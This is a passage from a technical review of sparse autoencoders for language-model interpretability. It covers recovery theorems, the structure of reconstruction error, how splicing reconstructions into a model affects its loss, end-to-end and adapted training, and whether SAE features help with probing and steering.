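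Two features that always occur together violate these assumptions however much data there is. Every patch that contains one also contains the other, so the patches never intersect in a line along either feature's direction. If the two coefficients always share the same value t, the features contribute t(d1 + d2), and a single feature along d1 + d2 reconstructs the same activations with one fewer nonzero coefficient. If the coefficients vary separately, a dictionary still needs two features, but any two directions in the plane of d1 and d2 work, as long as all the activations lie between them when coefficients cannot be negative. Such a dictionary has the same error and the same number of active features as the right one, so no objective based only on those two quantities can distinguish them.

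### Recovery theorems for SAEs

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask when minimizing an SAE's reconstruction error recovers the true features. Their SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty, and its encoder uses the same weights as its decoder. They assume that the true features fire independently. They argue that when the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions minimize the error, but the codes are wrong. One of their examples uses the three directions from the worked example, up to a rotation. With these directions, the SAE turns the true code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) into (0.3, 0, 0).

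The encoder causes only part of that loss. The code (0.4, 0.2, 0) decodes to the same activation as (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), so no encoder could determine from the activation which code was right. The claim about the minimum also fails for polygons. Cui and colleagues allow the SAE more features than there are true ones, and with four features it can use two opposite directions on each axis and reconstruct every activation exactly. The three true directions leave an error whenever two of them fire together. Without a sparsity penalty, training therefore favors the wrong directions, which is a worse problem for the SAE than Cui and colleagues suggest.

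Cui and colleagues' positive result covers features so rare that almost no activation contains two. In that case, the true directions recover every code as long as no two of them have a positive overlap. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can meet that condition, so it excludes 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, as well as the 200 features in 20 dimensions on which they test the theory. The solution also need not be unique when the SAE has exactly as many features as the data, although they claim it is. If the true directions point both ways along the two axes of a plane, turning all four by 45 degrees gives another ReLU SAE with no error.

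Real activations are not known to meet any of these conditions. SAEs for language models typically use dozens of features per activation, far more than one, and there is no evidence that the true features fire independently.

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues reweight the reconstruction error so that dimensions that mix many features count less. They cannot observe the mixing in a real model, so they use variance as a stand-in and give more weight to dimensions with high variance. They tested this with TopK SAEs on the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. As with the GPT-2 features, a language model used written descriptions to predict where each feature fires. Reweighting raised the language model's accuracy in every layer, by an average of 3.8 percentage points over baselines that ranged from 72% to 80%. This is good evidence that the features became easier to describe, but it does not test the recovery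 theorem.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that under specific conditions on the features and their coefficients, an SAE training method called bias adaptation recovers every true feature. The proof assumes that each activation is exactly a sum of a few feature directions with nonnegative coefficients. For example, the activation for a text about a burglary might combine the directions for "muddy footprint" and "broken window". Bias adaptation adjusts the bias of each SAE feature during training so that the feature fires rarely but does not go dead.

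This is a stronger kind of result than a uniqueness theorem because it covers the training process as well as the best possible solution, but the proof applies to a simplified version of the method. For language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues use a variant that adapts the biases in groups. They report that this variant matches the best available trade-off between error and sparsity, and that its features are more consistent between training runs than those of TopK SAEs. It is unknown whether the activations of such a model are exact sparse sums, and the errors that trained SAEs leave don't support the idea.

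### Conditions that can be measured

Nelson and colleagues set a more modest goal. They call an SAE identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. Researchers can test this without knowing the true features. If the results don't match, at least one run has failed to find the true features, but matching results could also both be wrong.

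Nelson and colleagues make the restricted isometry property measurable by requiring it only for combinations of features that occur. For almost every pair of inputs, the property must hold for the set of features that fire on either input. They prove that if two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct almost every activation with an error of at most ε, their dictionaries and codes nearly match, and the mismatch shrinks to zero as ε does. They also assume that any feature is sometimes the only one two inputs share, which excludes features that always occur together. They found that another assumption, about how much the coefficients vary, was too weak when they formalized the proof in the Lean proof checker with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and they replaced it with a stronger one.

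They then change the standard TopK SAE in three ways:

- **Signed coefficients.** AbsTopK keeps the k sums that are largest in absolute value, including negative ones. Ordinary SAEs often learn a direction and its opposite as separate features. Such a pair has an absolute overlap of 1, so the coherence condition no longer guarantees anything.
- **An overlap penalty.** For each activation, the loss includes the squared overlaps among the 2k features with the largest sums.
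- **A multistep encoder.** The encoder corrects its code over five steps, which frees it from the rank limit on a single pass.

Nelson and colleagues added these changes one after another and trained several SAEs of each kind on Pythia-160M and on the vision model DINOv2. The table gives the error as a share of the activation's squared length. Code agreement is the number of features that fire in both runs divided by the number that fire in either.

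| SAE | Error, Pythia | Code agreement, Pythia | Direction similarity, Pythia | Error, DINOv2 | Code agreement, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
| Signed coefficients | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| With multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

On Pythia, signed coefficients alone gave the largest gain in agreement. Two runs shared roughly 31 of the 40 features that fire on an activation, compared with 23 for TopK, but the error was slightly larger. Adding the overlap penalty helped on DINOv2 but reduced the gain on Pythia. The multistep encoder reduced the error by about a tenth, but its runs agreed less than those of the ordinary TopK SAE on both models, even though it had produced almost perfect agreement on synthetic data.

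The amortization gap does not seem to be the main reason runs disagree on real activations. When Nelson and colleagues replaced each encoder with a greedy iterative solver and kept the learned dictionary, the two runs shared fewer features in every case. They suspect the remaining disagreement comes mostly from training, though dictionaries that are too small could also cause it.

The theorem's conditions are easier to check than those of earlier results, but these SAEs do not clearly meet them. An error of 0.166 of the squared length means that the missing part is about 41% as long as the activation, while the theorem guarantees close agreement only as the error approaches zero. The overlap penalty lowered the average measured overlap on Pythia from 0.183 to 0.114, but the theorem requires a limit that holds for almost every pair of inputs. Nelson and colleagues also caution that meeting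 the condition would not show that an SAE had found the true features, or that its codes would stay stable on data unlike its training set.

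## What does the reconstruction leave out?

Researchers sometimes call an SAE's reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, its dark matter. The error could be noise, features the dictionary has not learned yet, or damage done by the SAE, and whether better SAEs could remove it depends on which of these it is.

### The error floor

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how the error falls as the dictionary grows. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes and measured the unexplained share of the variance. A power law, in which every doubling of the dictionary removes the same fraction of the error, fitted much better once they added a constant. Their formula for GPT-4 depends on the number of features, M, and the number that may fire, k. With k = 128 it becomes

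error ≈ 2.14 M^(−0.22) + 0.177

Doubling M reduces the first term by about 14% but leaves the second, a constant, unchanged. At M = 16 million features, the size of the paper's largest SAE, the formula gives an error of 0.23, about three quarters of which comes from the constant. The constant depends only weakly on sparsity, and is 0.199 at k = 32.

Gao and colleagues extrapolated this floor from the sizes they tested. It cannot hold at every size, since an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct activations perfectly. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which an SAE reconstructs only slightly better as it grows. To test this, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries, the same number as in GPT-2 small's activations. The exponent relating error to dictionary size was about −0.04 on the noise and about −0.26 on GPT-2's activations, so a tenfold larger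 dictionary would remove about 9% of the error on noise and 45% on activations. The error from a noisy component would therefore look constant over any practical range of sizes. The experiment shows that noise could produce the floor, but doesn't establish that activations contain noise.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the reconstruction error. They used 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest.

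The first regression predicts the squared length of the error from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. It explained between 70% and 95% of the variance, depending on the SAE. The second predicts the error vector itself as e ≈ Bx plus a constant, where B is a matrix. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, averaged over the vector's coordinates, with lower scores for wider SAEs and for those with a higher L0. Shi and colleagues caution that this average can differ from the share of the total error explained, because it gives every coordinate equal weight regardless of how much it varies.

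A linear map might predict the error because the dictionary is missing some features. Suppose the true features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary contains only the first. The reconstruction of the activation (3, 2) is then (3, 0), and the error is (0, 2). A matrix that keeps the second coordinate and sets the first to zero gives the right error for every input. A missing feature therefore leaves a linearly predictable error, provided its direction is perpendicular to the learned ones. Mistakes in the coefficients of learned features are often harder to predict. If a feature has a threshold of 0.5, a coefficient t leaves an error of t below the threshold and no error above it, so the error is not a linear function of t.

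Engels and colleagues accordingly split the error into a linear part, Bx, and a nonlinear part, e − Bx. They examined layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B most closely, using SAEs with an L0 near 60 and between 16,000 and 1 million features. The total unexplained share of the variance followed

0.186 + 2.708 M^(−0.317)

while the nonlinear part stayed near 0.122 at every size. Since only the linear part shrinks as the dictionary grows, they attribute the shrinking term to features that larger dictionaries learn. The table evaluates these fits at the smallest and largest sizes, and in the limit of an infinitely large dictionary.

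| Part of the unexplained variance | 16,384 features | 1,048,576 features | Limit of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features not yet learned | 0.125 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Other linear error | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Total | 0.311 | 0.219 | 0.186 |

Making the dictionary 64 times larger removes less than a third of the error, and the nonlinear share of what remains rises from 39% to 56%. The last column assumes that these trends continue beyond a million features. The trends may also not hold in every layer, since the nonlinear part fell somewhat as the dictionary grew in the earlier and later layers that Engels and colleagues checked. All these figures are shares of total variance, which one dominant direction can distort, as Delisle and Tan showed.

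The pattern also appears on individual tokens. A small SAE's squared error on a token, multiplied by a constant, predicts a larger SAE's error on that token well, so large and small SAEs mostly have high error in the same contexts. As the SAE grows, the linear error on a token shrinks but the nonlinear error hardly changes.

### Where the nonlinear error comes from

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues model the error as a sum of three parts:

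e = unlearned features + dense component + introduced error

The dense component is anything in the activation, such as noise, that is neither a sparse sum of features nor confined to a few dimensions. The introduced error comes from the SAE's mistakes about the features it has learned. Engels and colleagues argue that the linear error is mostly unlearned features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

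The lengths of the linear and nonlinear errors give one piece of evidence about what they contain. Suppose an activation is built from two on-off features, of size 2 along the first axis and size 3 along the second. The possible nonzero activations are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), and the weighted sum 2x₁ + 3x₂ gives their squared lengths exactly: 4, 9 and 13. More generally, a linear function should be able to predict the squared length of a vector made of sparse, nearly perpendicular features. Linear predictions were almost perfect for whole activations, but notably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

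Engels and colleagues also trained one new SAE on the linear part of a 16,000-feature SAE's error and another on the nonlinear part, which was about equally large. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points harder to predict from written descriptions. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The test may also be weak, because a wrong coefficient produces an error along a feature's direction, and an SAE can learn to reconstruct that too.

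A synthetic experiment gives stronger support. Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions in place of activations because they know which features the reconstructions contain. They deleted features from the dictionary to imitate unlearned ones, and added noise either to the activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and their estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the output. Each estimate's correlation with the other noise was at most 0.14. But when they built the activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. The split is therefore informative only if a model's true features are arranged much like the ones SAEs learn.

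The linear and nonlinear parts of the error each mix unlearned features with errors the SAE introduces. When unlearned features overlap with learned ones, as superposition implies, a linear map recovers only part of them, and the rest counts as nonlinear error. Conversely, an SAE that returned 90% of every coefficient would leave an error of 0.1x, which is linear in the activation x but comes entirely from the SAE. The reconstructions in this study were about 10% too short, but this shrinkage does not explain most of the linear error, because the linear error's cosine with the activation was only about 0.5, and pure shrinkage would give a cosine of 1.

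If the SAE does introduce the nonlinear error, its one-pass encoder is an obvious possible cause. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy iterative solver, and kept the dictionary and the number of active features fixed. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part fell only from 0.122 to 0.117. The encoder's suboptimal codes (the amortization gap) therefore seem to explain little of the nonlinear error, unless gradient pursuit also missed much better codes. The dictionary and the sparsity limit are then the likelier causes.

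### Are the errors unusually harmful?

In GPT-2 small, Gurnee (2024), *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced each activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original, then measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence. For SAEs on the residual stream, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the reconstruction as with the random point, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Errors building up over many tokens did not explain it either, because the ratio was usually still above 2 when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

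A commenter on Gurnee's post tentatively suggested that an SAE may learn roughly the right directions but get the coefficients slightly wrong. Its errors would then lie along directions that the model uses, whereas a random vector in a space of hundreds of dimensions mostly points in directions that matter less.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that the comparison was unfair for a related reason. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but Gurnee's random vectors favor no direction. Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two activations unrelated to the one they were changing, and scaled it to the length of the SAE error. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a mixture of features. They tried this with real activations and with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance,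 and the results were similar. At layer 6, the new baseline changed the output about as much as the SAE error did. In other layers, the two effects were generally closer than with Gurnee's vectors, but how close varied considerably.

Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier attempt at a realistic baseline, which moved the activation toward another activation. Moving in that direction subtracts some of the original activation, which is especially disruptive, so the baseline made random changes look more harmful than they should.

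The two results are compatible. SAE errors are more harmful than ordinary random vectors of the same length, and roughly as harmful as a step in a direction along which real activations differ. Lee and Heimersheim's result makes the errors less mysterious but is only mildly reassuring, because the difference between two unrelated activations contains content unrelated to the current text. Gurnee's finding also extends beyond GPT-2. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, measured a ratio of 2.99 in OpenLLaMA-3B, again with ordinary random vectors as the baseline.

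### What the errors do inside the model

Engels and colleagues found that adding back either part of the error reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions, even if it contains few new features. But the loss is averaged over ordinary text, so it does not show what the model uses the errors for.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* traces SAE errors on one grammatical task in Gemma-2-2B. The model reads a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate" and must continue it with a verb that agrees with "girls". At the last token, the experimenters replaced the errors in the residual stream with their averages over the dataset, in every layer except the last two. This lowered the model's preference for the correct verb form to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the unmodified model's preference and 0 is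 its preference when everything is averaged.

When they then restored about 25 SAE features at layers 18 and 19 to their values in the unmodified model, but left the errors averaged, the score rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. On this task, the model seems to use the errors mainly to compute a small number of later features, which the SAEs do capture. The errors in layers 11 to 18 mattered most, and averaging only those reduced the score to about 0.3.

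The experimenters suspect cross-layer superposition, in which the model builds a feature over several layers and the SAEs capture only the finished version. But Shi and colleagues note that spreading a feature over layers does not by itself guarantee an error in an SAE at one layer. A simpler explanation is that the errors contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. The experimenters find this odd, because it would mean that SAEs at about a dozen successive layers all missed features for something as common as verb agreement.

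A commenter also suggested that removing the errors might just produce activations unlike any the model normally computes, causing later layers to malfunction. This cannot be the whole explanation, because copying the errors from a prompt with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, pushed the model toward the other verb form. The errors therefore carry information about the particular prompt. Separating linear from nonlinear error would help to distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not do this. It also covers only one task in one model.

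### Candidates for the missing content

**Rare features.** An SAE has a limited number of features, and rare ones reduce the average error least. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives evidence that missing rare features make up part of the linear error. It compares SAEs specialized in clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B. On clinical text, the specialized SAEs left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of it. This would be expected if the general-purpose SAEs had no room for many medical features. The specialized SAEs' remaining error was mostly nonlinear, which fits the account of Engels and colleagues.

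A larger dictionary might not help with rare features if the extra directions go to common ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that trace a curve or surface instead of a single direction. An SAE can approximate such a feature more closely by using more directions for it. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error on a curved feature represented by n directions is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the SAE can gain more by adding directions to common curved features than by learning rare ones. Nobody knows α or β for a real model. In toy tests where the curved features also varied in strength, SAEs stopped benefiting after relatively few directions, so the problem may not arise in practice.

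**Always-active directions.** A sparse code has little room for a component that is present on almost every token, because it would use up one of the few active features each time. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives evidence that such components exist. It took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the subspace spanned by its most frequently active features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned far fewer features that fire very often. Deleting a subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the frequent features reflect something in the residual stream and are not just a product of training. This is only indirect evidence about what the reconstruction leaves out, because the first SAE had captured these directions, not left them in its error.

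**Interactions between features.** SAEs add features independently, so they could miss information in how features combine. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives some evidence for this. GPT-2's output hardly changes when a real activation is moved a short distance. Synthetic activations built from SAE features lacked this plateau, even when they matched some of the statistics and geometry of real feature activations.

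Claflin tested for interactions directly by predicting the SAE's error from its features, using a weighted sum of the coefficients and a term built from products of pairs of coefficients. Together, the two terms removed 23% of the error and lowered the ratio of the SAE's effect to that of random errors from 2.99 to 2.1. But the weighted sum accounted for 95.5% of the correction. It has the same form as an SAE's own decoder, so it needs no interactions, and Claflin accepts that much larger SAEs might learn some of what it captured. The initial error was also unusually high, at about 0.37 compared with 0.136 for the SAE as trained, because Claflin kept only the 250 strongest features for this test.

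Claflin then trained the SAE and both correction terms together, which reduced the reconstruction error by 41% relative to an SAE alone. The weighted sum alone reduced the KL divergence by 50.9%, and adding the products increased the reduction to 51.9%. Pairwise interactions of this kind therefore account for very little of the errors' effect on the model's output.

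## Does the model still behave the same on reconstructed activations?

Researchers test how an SAE's reconstructions affect a model's behavior by splicing them into the model. They run the model up to one layer, replace each token's activation with its reconstruction, and let the unchanged later layers finish the computation. In most tests the spliced model still predicts text far better than chance, but it can be much worse than the original, depending on the layer and the task.

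### Scores for a spliced model

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The simplest score for an SAE is the added cross-entropy, which is the loss after splicing minus the loss before. It is measured in nats, or in bits if the logarithm has base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

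KL divergence compares the whole distributions. If the original model gives a token probability p and the spliced model gives it q, then

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If the first token comes next, the cross-entropy has not changed, but the KL divergence is 0.64 nats. Increases and decreases in cross-entropy can also cancel over a long text, whereas KL divergence is never negative.

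Many papers instead report the "loss recovered", which compares splicing with deleting the activation, that is, setting it to zero:

loss recovered = (loss when deleted − loss when spliced) / (loss when deleted − original loss)

If a model's loss is 3.0 originally, 3.2 with an SAE's reconstruction spliced in, and 12.0 with the residual stream deleted, the SAE scores (12.0 − 3.2)/(12.0 − 3.0), or 98%. An SAE that raised the loss twice as much, to 3.4, would still score 96%. The scores are high because deleting the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed, and almost any reconstruction is better than that. If deletion had raised the loss only to 4.0, the first SAE would have scored 80% with the same predictions.

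The missing 2% is 0.2 nats per token, which can be as large as the difference in loss between a large model and a much smaller one. Gao and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the pretraining compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the spliced one. In 2024, their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, but the spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

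Gao and colleagues also checked whether an SAE's squared error predicts how much it increases the model's loss. Among SAEs that differed only in dictionary size, the added loss followed a power law in squared error. Changing k after training broke this relation. The relation also differed between training methods, with TopK SAEs adding less loss than other SAEs with the same squared error.

### What public SAEs cost

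In 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal spliced public SAEs into three models as part of the work on their bound. The table gives losses in bits per token and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a text.

| Model and layer | Loss, original | Loss, spliced | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
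| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 54.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 63.4% | 58.2% |

The losses are high partly because the texts were only 32 tokens long and partly because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal averaged each prediction with a uniform guess to keep the loss bounded. Added loss is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls on a task. Splicing added about twice as much loss in Llama as in Gemma. Llama's accuracy also fell further on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, but Gemma's fell further on HellaSwag.

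With the SAE suite for the chat-tuned Qwen3 models, the damage from splicing in reconstructions depends on the layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found little damage in the first two layers, much more in layers 2 to 4, and gradually less from layer 5 on. They suggest that the model mixes features more heavily in layers 2 to 4, but they didn't test this. SAEs on attention outputs generally did more damage than those on the residual stream or MLP outputs.

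He and colleagues also doubled L0 from 80 to 160. This barely changed the variance explained but generally reduced the added loss, so someone choosing L0 by variance explained alone would see little reason to use the extra features. L0 can have a larger effect on variance explained. In two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, Delisle and Tan measured 22.6% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 38 and 18.6% at 76. Outside the dominant direction, the figures were 23.8% and 19.7%, so the distortion they found in other models is small here.

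### A bound on the original model's loss

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's bound is 7.92 bits at 95% confidence. This includes 6.21 bits for the spliced model's loss, 0.92 for the average loss gap, 0.75 for the limited sample of 10,000 test texts, and 0.05 for Δη, which accounts for texts that need features missing from the calibration sample.

The bound for Llama is informative by the paper's standard because it is below 16.97 bits, the score of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The bounds for GPT-2 small (8.28 bits, against 15.62 for a uniform guess) and Gemma-2B (7.72 against 17.97) are also informative. Testing the original model directly gives a tighter bound on its loss, 5.50 bits for Llama, so computing the bound through the SAE is useful only as a test of the SAE, since a bad reconstruction makes the bound loose.

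The results for other layers of Llama-3-8B show how lenient this test is. The last column gives the value the bound would approach with unlimited test data, if the measured terms stayed the same.

| Layer | Loss, spliced | KL divergence | Same most likely token | Limit of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 1% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 0% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 12.1 | 7.7 | 15% | 19.32 |
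| 16 | 10.7 | 5.9 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 3.0 | 47% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 50% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 67% | 7.17 |

Layer 20 passes, although the spliced model agrees with the original on the most likely token only 36% of the time. The bound counts the increase in loss from splicing twice, because the spliced model's loss already includes it. If every text were covered, the bound would stay informative until splicing added about 5.8 bits per token to the original model's loss of 5.3. Layer 16, where splicing adds 5.4 bits, fails only because 5% of test texts needed a feature outside the calibration sample.

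The bound is also pessimistic about those texts, because it assumes the worst possible change in loss on each one. At layer 30, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed every feature that appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text, about 14% of the dictionary. About 89% of test texts then needed at least one removed feature, and the bound rose to 22.9 bits, but the spliced model's loss changed only in the fourth decimal place.

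Later layers might give better results because their SAEs are more accurate, or because the errors have fewer layers left in which to grow. Comparing the original and spliced computations after each further block helps separate these explanations. With splicing at layers 4 and 8, a noticeable initial difference grew sharply within one or two blocks. At layers 12 to 20, the difference started smaller but accumulated, and from layer 24 on, it started small and hardly grew. If having fewer layers left were the whole explanation, the initial differences would have been about equal. They were smaller in later layers, so the later SAEs must also be more accurate.

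GPT-2 small shows no such pattern. Its bounds were close together at every layer tested, from 0 to 10, so the trend in Llama depends on the particular model and its SAEs. Some of the damage in Llama's early layers may also come from discarding features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 features per activation to treat all the SAEs alike, but the Llama SAE was trained to use 192.

With differences this large, a single score for a whole model is not very informative. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) defines such a score by splicing each layer in turn and averaging the KL divergences. For the eight Llama layers above, the average would be 6.0 bits, far from the value at either end.

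The certificate covers average loss on text like the test text. It remained informative when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not on entirely random tokens. It also doesn't establish what individual features mean. When they reassigned the coefficients to the wrong features, the loss gap grew substantially in all three models, but as they point out, the same could happen with an uninterpretable dictionary.

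### Training the SAE on the model's output

Ordinary SAE training doesn't account for the later layers, so an SAE may use features to represent variation that has little effect on the output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) dropped the reconstruction error from the loss. They inserted the SAE into the model during training and minimized the KL divergence between the original model's output distribution and that of the model with the SAE, along with an L1 penalty. The language model's weights stayed fixed.

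At equal L0, between 50 and 300, these end-to-end SAEs increased GPT-2 small's loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 that increase the loss by similar amounts. Without an SAE, GPT-2 small's loss on the same text was 3.139 nats.

| Training | L0 | Features that ever fire | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
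| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

However, the spliced model may compute the same output in a different way. If the later layers used only the sum of two coordinates, the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) would give identical outputs, and end-to-end training would not favor the correct one. Something like this seems to happen. The purely end-to-end SAE had much larger errors than the ordinary one at every later layer, and Braun and colleagues also found that its features were not robust to a change of random seed.

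Braun and colleagues' remedy is the SAE in the last row. Its loss includes the squared difference between the original and spliced activations at every layer after layer 6, but not at layer 6 itself. Its errors in those later layers were almost the same as the ordinary SAE's, and it kept most of the gain in sparsity. This makes it less likely that the model reaches its output by a different route, although similar activations at each layer don't prove that the computation between layers is the same. They also concede that the extra terms may encourage features that matter less to the output.

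End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) argues that a short fine-tune is enough. Its SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M train on reconstruction error alone for 475 million tokens, then on reconstruction error and KL divergence for the last 25 million. Keeping reconstruction error in the loss also limits how far the SAE's output can drift from the original activation.

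### Adapting the model to its SAE

The opposite approach is to keep the SAE fixed and change the model. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) fine-tuned language models around already trained SAEs using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, a rank-10 update has 20,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

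With Gemma Scope SAEs, adapting the model closed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy gap between the spliced and original models. If the original loss were 3.0 and the spliced loss 3.2, this would lower the spliced loss to between 3.09 and 3.14. The adapted models also did better on benchmarks with the SAE in place, and the method worked with several SAEs inserted at once. However, the loss rose on 37% of tokens.

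More fundamentally, the SAE now describes a different model. This may not matter to someone who plans to run the adapted model with the SAE inserted. But it matters when investigating why the original model gave a particular answer, because a lower loss after adaptation is no evidence that the SAE captured what the original model used. End-to-end training avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged.

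### Probing codes and raw activations

A reconstruction can have a low average loss and still lack one kind of information. Deshpande's readout-preserving SAEs, for instance, changed GPT-2's output less on ordinary text but did worse on the indirect-object task. To test directly for a chosen kind of information, researchers fit one probe to the raw activation and another to the SAE's code, then compare how accurately the probes predict a labeled property of the text.

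In principle, a probe on the whole code can do anything that a probe on the reconstruction can. A readout with weights w gives the reconstruction a score of

w·x̂ = Σ z_i (w·d_i) + w·b_dec

which is itself a weighted sum of the coefficients plus a constant. A probe on the raw activation can also use the reconstruction error, because its score includes w·e. The code has a different potential advantage. If one feature matches the property, a probe can find it from a few examples, whereas a probe on the raw activation has to learn thousands of weights.

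Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested for this advantage in settings where it should be largest, with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Probes on SAE codes did better than ordinary methods on some datasets. But adding them to a collection of ordinary methods, and choosing the best method for each dataset, did not consistently improve performance.

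Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025 for probes that detect harmful requests. Probes on a small number of SAE features worked on requests like those in the training data, but were clearly worse than probes on raw activations for other kinds of request. Probes fitted to the reconstructions also did worse on these other requests, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

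Both studies concern properties that researchers already have labels for. An SAE could still help find properties that nobody has thought to label, since fitting a probe requires knowing what to look for.

### Steering

Researchers can also use SAE features to steer a model, which means changing its behavior by adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes. He et al., for example, selected features that were active during a refusal and used them to make Qwen3 models refuse requests. Researchers often choose features by their descriptions, so it matters whether a feature that is easy to describe also steers well.

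Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well a language model's descriptions predicted where features activate. To score steering, they had a language model rate whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, each from 0 to 2. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any rating makes the score zero.

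Across all 90 SAEs, interpretability and steering had a rank correlation of 0.298 (Kendall's τ). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was much higher for sparse codes than for dense ones. It was 0.54 among the 15 SAEs with an L0 near 50, and −0.22 at an L0 of 520, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most of the public SAEs discussed here have an L0 closer to 50 than to 520, so interpretability may predict steering better for them than it did across all 90.

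Wang and colleagues suspected that features with no effect on the output were obscuring the relationship. They amplified each feature, measured how much the probability of the most likely next token changed, and kept groups of features that caused large changes in either direction. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen-2.5-3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B. Part of the gain may come from trying several groups for each SAE and keeping the one that steered best.

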